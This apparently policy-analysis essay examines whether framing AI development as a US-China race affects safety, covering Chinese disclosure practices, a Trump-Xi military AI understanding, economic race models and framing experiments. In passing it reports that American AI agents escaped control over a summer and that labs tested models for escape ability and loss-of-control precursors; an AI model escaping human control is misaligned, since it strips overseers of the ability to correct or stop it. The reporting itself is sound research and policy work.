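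Officials were also testing models before 2026. In July 2025 CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that nine were rated medium-risk and only four were rated lower, and that CAICT has kept most of its reported results anonymous. Buyers can't use anonymous results to choose a safer model, so tests like these do little to create competition over safety. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities were building a new benchmark to address concerns including data leaks and false answers.

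China published its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September. Thorbecke reports that it explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. The framework is a policy document, not a law, and the legislation could focus mostly on content and data. Still, China's stated definition of risk broadened during the rivalry, whereas the critics' theory would predict narrowing.

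Several Chinese companies also changed their safety practices that autumn. Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of severe risks, the first from a major Chinese developer. DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu ran security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba added new safeguards to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

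### Whose 857 models

Thorbecke contrasts these steps with an analysis of 857 model releases, of which only 3.6 per cent came with a published safety report. The analysis was done by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, and reported by Reuters. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists the nine companies that released the models, all of them Chinese: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. The count therefore can't show whether American companies did better.

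Of 857 model releases, the researchers found 31 with a safety result that they could match to the particular model. They found no safety disclosure for 813, and some disclosure but no matching result for the other 13. Only nine of the 31 matched results were available by launch, so if "came with" means that a customer could read the result on the day of release, the right figure is 1.1 per cent of all releases.

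The nine companies released about 95 models each in less than six years, so the total must include many minor versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly but published nothing on 20 small variants would score badly. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. The count stops on 15 September 2026, just before most of the reports that Thorbecke describes. It is a useful baseline, and repeating the count a year later would show whether the autumn's reports began a regular practice or were exceptions.

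### Why Chinese companies changed

If Chinese companies were competing over safety, they would use it to win customers, but nobody has shown that Tencent or DeepSeek gained customers this way. The House committee's report attributes the spread of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and good performance. The companies do have a reason to compete over safety, because the committee found their models in wide use in the United States and wants to replace them, and an independent evaluation could reassure nervous American buyers.

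The Communist Party has a different motive, which is to keep domestic control. Thorbecke argues that a government obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they threaten its power, even while its officials dismiss existential risk as American fearmongering. This convincingly explains why Beijing would want rules about loss of control over AI. It doesn't explain the timing, since the party cared just as much about control from 2021 to 2025, when companies were publishing almost nothing.

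Foreign alarm better fits the timing of the new documents, which appeared after American AI agents had escaped over the summer and after the British and American governments had tested Kimi K3's ability to attack computers. Moonshot's later decision to reduce that ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro looks like a response, although the sequence alone doesn't prove it. Chinese models had also become more capable, so there was more to test. A Shanghai safety laboratory found precursors of loss of control in five leading open-weight models, and it is unlikely to have found them in the models of 2022.

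Foreign alarm and greater capability probably explain why the change came in 2026, while the party's interest in control explains why officials encouraged it. Rivalry may have helped by making Chinese companies want foreign customers, but there is little evidence of a race over safety. Some of the steps also had commercial uses. Alibaba can charge for access to a closed model, which is harder once competitors have downloaded the weights.

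Moonshot's decision to weaken its model's hacking abilities is more interesting, because it could make the model less useful for legitimate security work. Evidence that Chinese companies had given up profitable features like this without an order from Beijing would greatly strengthen the case that companies compete on safety.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September, when their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

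Bessent gave the American account the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding in 2024, but only about decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

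*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The two sides would first have to define a "major" action and decide what counts as human involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but may have no real control over the attack. Verification would be even harder, because an observer can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person or a program launched it.

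Trump told reporters that he and Xi wanted some "joint guardrails", but in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent saw no conflict, saying that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

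His distinction helps explain what rivals can agree on. The incident channel and the military understanding count against the critics' prediction about cooperation, but neither requires a company to delay a model or a government to admit an inspector. A joint limit on AI systems that improve themselves would require both delays and inspections. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that managing such systems will require international cooperation. The accounts from Shenzhen do not suggest that the presidents discussed a joint limit.

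## Whether talk of national rivalry speeds the race or changes public support

Anyone who argues for AI safety as a way of beating China is betting that talk of a race won't make developers race harder, and that it will win support for safety measures people would otherwise reject. Economists' models of AI races help to judge the first assumption, and survey experiments, mostly about climate policy, help to judge the second.

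### Two teams and how much they mind losing

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model, which has five variables. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and µ.
- The upper limit µ shows how much skill matters. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.
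- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- The number of teams is n.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

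In an example with µ = 0.8 and e = 0.5, two teams have each chosen a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e = 0.4, so the team gains 0.0125 × 0.4 = 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster rises by 1 percentage point, which lowers the team's expected value by 0.005. The two effects cancel out, so neither team wants to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

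If enmity rises to 1, winning is worth 0.8 instead of 0.4, so the same cut in safety gains a team 0.01 and still loses it 0.005. Both teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. In general, teams that don't know their capabilities choose safety s = µ ÷ (e × n), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With five teams and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 68 per cent.

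The model gives different answers when teams know more. The table applies its formulas to two teams with µ = 0.8.

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 57% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 64% | 49% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% | 73% |

More enmity always increases the risk, but by widely varying amounts. Doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 triples the risk in one column and adds only nine percentage points in another.

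In this model, talk of national rivalry can raise risk only by raising e, which measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. The model can't show whether such talk does raise e. A speech about China may not make losing seem any worse to a company that already badly wants to beat its competitors at home. A president's speech could also lower e, and make the race safer, by convincing both sides that losing control of AI would be far worse than coming second. Unlike an argument from national power, an argument that safe products sell better gives nobody a new reason to fear a rival's success.

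### Rewards, penalties and shared danger

Later models add ways to slow the race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which careful teams can reward or punish others. Careless teams develop faster but may lose all their winnings in a disaster. When carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large, teams choose safety without any incentive if the chance of disaster is above about 78 per cent. Below about 33 per cent, even the group as a whole does better by taking the risk. Between those figures, everyone would be better off if all the teams were careful, but carelessness spreads because careless teams win.

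In that middle range, punishments that slow careless teams can make safety the winning strategy, though they can also hold back useful innovation. Rewards that speed up careful teams avoid this drawback in several cases, which seems to support the competitiveness frame. However, the result depends on the assumptions that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk and that careful teams cause no disasters. If careful development of very powerful AI is still dangerous, a reward that speeds it up may increase the danger, much like the subsidies in the model by Jensen and colleagues. The result also depends on teams being able to see who was careless in the previous round, which outsiders often can't do with AI companies.

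In more recent models, a disaster hurts every competitor. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when there are more than a certain number of companies, all of them race, even though each expects building human-level AI to do it more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win. But according to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

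Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by one company, because rivals only partly match its slowdown. Gan also tries to measure how much of the danger comes from companies wanting to beat each other. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A shared rule on research would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. Removing only the competition between companies would close more than 90 per cent of the gap between those two risks.

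That figure depends on the order in which the model removes two causes of racing, the contest itself and each company's disregard for part of the danger it creates for the others. It falls to 65 per cent when Gan averages over both orders. Gan also assumed how fast companies race and then set the strength of the contest to match that speed. The model therefore shows what the desire to win could do, but doesn't measure how strong that desire is. It does predict that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because the accord requires audits but leaves each company with as much to gain from speed as before.

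Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that rivals can sometimes hold back without government intervention. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and two companies risk a shared disaster whenever the leader's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. Both companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

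Language could matter most in that intermediate range, where payoffs don't determine the outcome. A government that keeps announcing a race may lead both sides to expect one. This is an inference, since the model doesn't include speeches, but it gives a clearer reason to worry about rhetoric than the idea that speeches make people hate losing.

The models also differ on openness. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, hidden progress makes restraint harder. They differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and respond. Real developers and governments can also respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide. If so, reliable information about Chinese progress could reduce the pressure to race, even if vague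 alarm about it increases that pressure.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race game. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

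The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction. When the researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players, the clearest was imitation. In the fullest analysis, players had about 80 per cent higher odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just done so.

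Despite the title, the evidence on falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks when both had just played safely, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. These patterns came from a search after the main predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's carelessness, but it can't show that calling something a race makes them careless, because every pair played under the same competitive rules with the same description of the game.

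### A race by any other name

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. The risks they considered included weaker safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to talk about AI development that would encourage cooperation. The distinction matters because two governments that are not racing could start if each believes the other already has.

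Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based largely on a paper he co-wrote. China's main AI plan concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build such a system would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do talk about building human-level AI, but their companies spend far less on it than American ones.

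The article's most direct evidence that American rhetoric affects China is a remark from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The plan can't have silenced them, though, because later versions of China's official safety framework cover loss of control.

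Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a loop in which American alarm pushes China to speed up and Chinese progress then justifies more American alarm. She cites a $47.5 billion Chinese chipmaking fund as an example. But the fund followed American controls on chip exports, which would have given China good reason to make its own chips even if American officials had announced them without mentioning a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the more careful claim that racing itself, not just talk of it, makes opponents more likely to race.

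Defenders of the frame reply that the rivalry exists however people describe it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, disputes much of the race story but accepts that the competition is real. Those who think technological leadership is itself the safety policy would add that a country that stops talking about the race may lose it. American companies would also still have strong commercial reasons to race one another if speeches never mentioned China.

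Many specialists think the competition itself is dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied for the most severe, and on average the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. Assuming practical precautions, they put five risks above 10 per cent, and competition was not one of them, so they seem to think governments and companies can reduce the danger.

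The reply is right that there is a rivalry, but countries can compete without racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that going fast may not serve even a country's own interests. The first country to finish gets no prize if it can't control what it builds. Calling the situation a race assumes that there is a prize, and it is easier to change people's minds about that assumption than about the rivalry itself.

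### What reframing did for climate policy

Climate campaigners also bet, many years ago, that a different argument would win more support. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this idea in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. They randomly assigned each person a text that justified cutting emissions by one of four benefits: less climate risk, new technology and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health. They then measured support for climate policy, willingness to change behaviour, and intentions to act as an environmentally minded citizen.

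The differences between the groups were very small and not statistically significant. Among people who didn't think climate change was serious, some of the new arguments appeared to reduce support for climate policy, though that could have been chance. The economic and community arguments closely followed the wording of a 2012 experiment by Paul Bain and colleagues, which had found that such arguments worked on sceptics.

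Bernauer and McGrath suggest that people have heard so many claims about climate change that one more text hardly affects them. They advise governments to keep climate risk as the main argument, because an unproven alternative would take money and public attention away from it.

The researchers' results rule out a large general benefit from talking about green jobs, but not a modest one. If an argument raised support on a yes-or-no question from 50 to 55 per cent, which would be enough to decide a close vote, they would have missed the effect about 70 per cent of the time, even if they had pooled both experiments into four equal groups.

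Other experiments suggest that the choice of argument matters. Severson and Coleman found that arguments from economic fairness, science and non-religious morality increased overall support for climate policy, while arguments from economic efficiency did not. Myers and colleagues found that health arguments made people more hopeful, though this does not show that they became more supportive of a policy. Aklin and Urpelainen found that presenting climate change as a national or economic security issue could affect support for clean energy. This is the closest climate equivalent to an argument about beating China, but people who want their country to build more clean energy for the sake of security may not accept limits on AI for the same reason.

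### Voters, legislators and the word "China"

AI is newer to most voters than climate change, so a new argument might influence them more. But they may not need much persuading. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was substantial in all seven and highest in China, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, while political ideology made no clear difference.

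People in the two main rival countries are therefore among the strongest supporters of AI regulation. This suggests that describing the risk is already a good way to win support, and that supporters of regulation don't need the competitiveness frame to reach the right or the left. Still, it's easy to agree that AI requires regulation when the question mentions no downside. The survey did not test how people respond when told that a rule might let another country get ahead, which is the argument opponents of regulation use.

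Legislators hear that argument constantly. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Most of the article's examples concern AI spending or restrictions on China. The Defense Department's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the contractors Palantir and Scale AI pushed for more spending to counter China. AI was improving quickly in those years, so the request would probably have grown anyway.

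Industry also invoked China to oppose a safety rule for American companies. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. Appeals to rivalry can also produce limits, as the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models show, but most of the lobbying has opposed limits.

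Rivalry with China may have helped hold the Democrats together behind the 2022 clean-energy credits, but it did not turn opponents of the credits into supporters. The Democrats passed them without Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans whose districts benefited voted to cut the credits. This record doesn't support Werner's claim that hostile talk about China was the only argument that made American climate action possible.

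### Experiments that would settle it

To test whether words alone make people less careful, researchers could repeat the game designed by Fernández Domingos and Han and change only the description. Pairs in one group would read that they were two companies developing AI, while pairs in a second group would read that they came from rival countries and that the winner would dominate the loser. The payments would be the same, so if the second group chose unsafe development more often, the language would have caused it. A third group could play for a larger prize under the neutral description, to compare the effect of words with the effect of real competition. Some of the players should be people who build AI for a living.

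A survey of voters could randomly vary the reason given for a policy: protection from AI disasters, economic advantage, beating China, or no reason at all. Each person would judge several measures separately, including compulsory tests before release, tax credits for safety research and public spending on more powerful AI. Half of each group would also read that the tests could delay American models by three months while China carried on. To reliably detect a change in support from 50 to 55 per cent, the survey would need about 1,600 people in each group, or twice as many to detect it among only those who read the warning. Asking them again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

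If the argument about China increased support for compulsory tests even among people who had read about the delay, that would be good evidence that it can win support for binding limits. If it increased support for tax credits and spending but reduced support for the tests, it would be strengthening political support for AI while weakening support for safety.

Legislators need a separate test because they answer to party leaders and donors as well as voters. Few would fill in a survey, but researchers could send briefings on the same safety bill to the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, randomly varying the arguments each one receives. The researchers could then count how many in each group sponsored the bill and how many voted for amendments that removed its binding parts.
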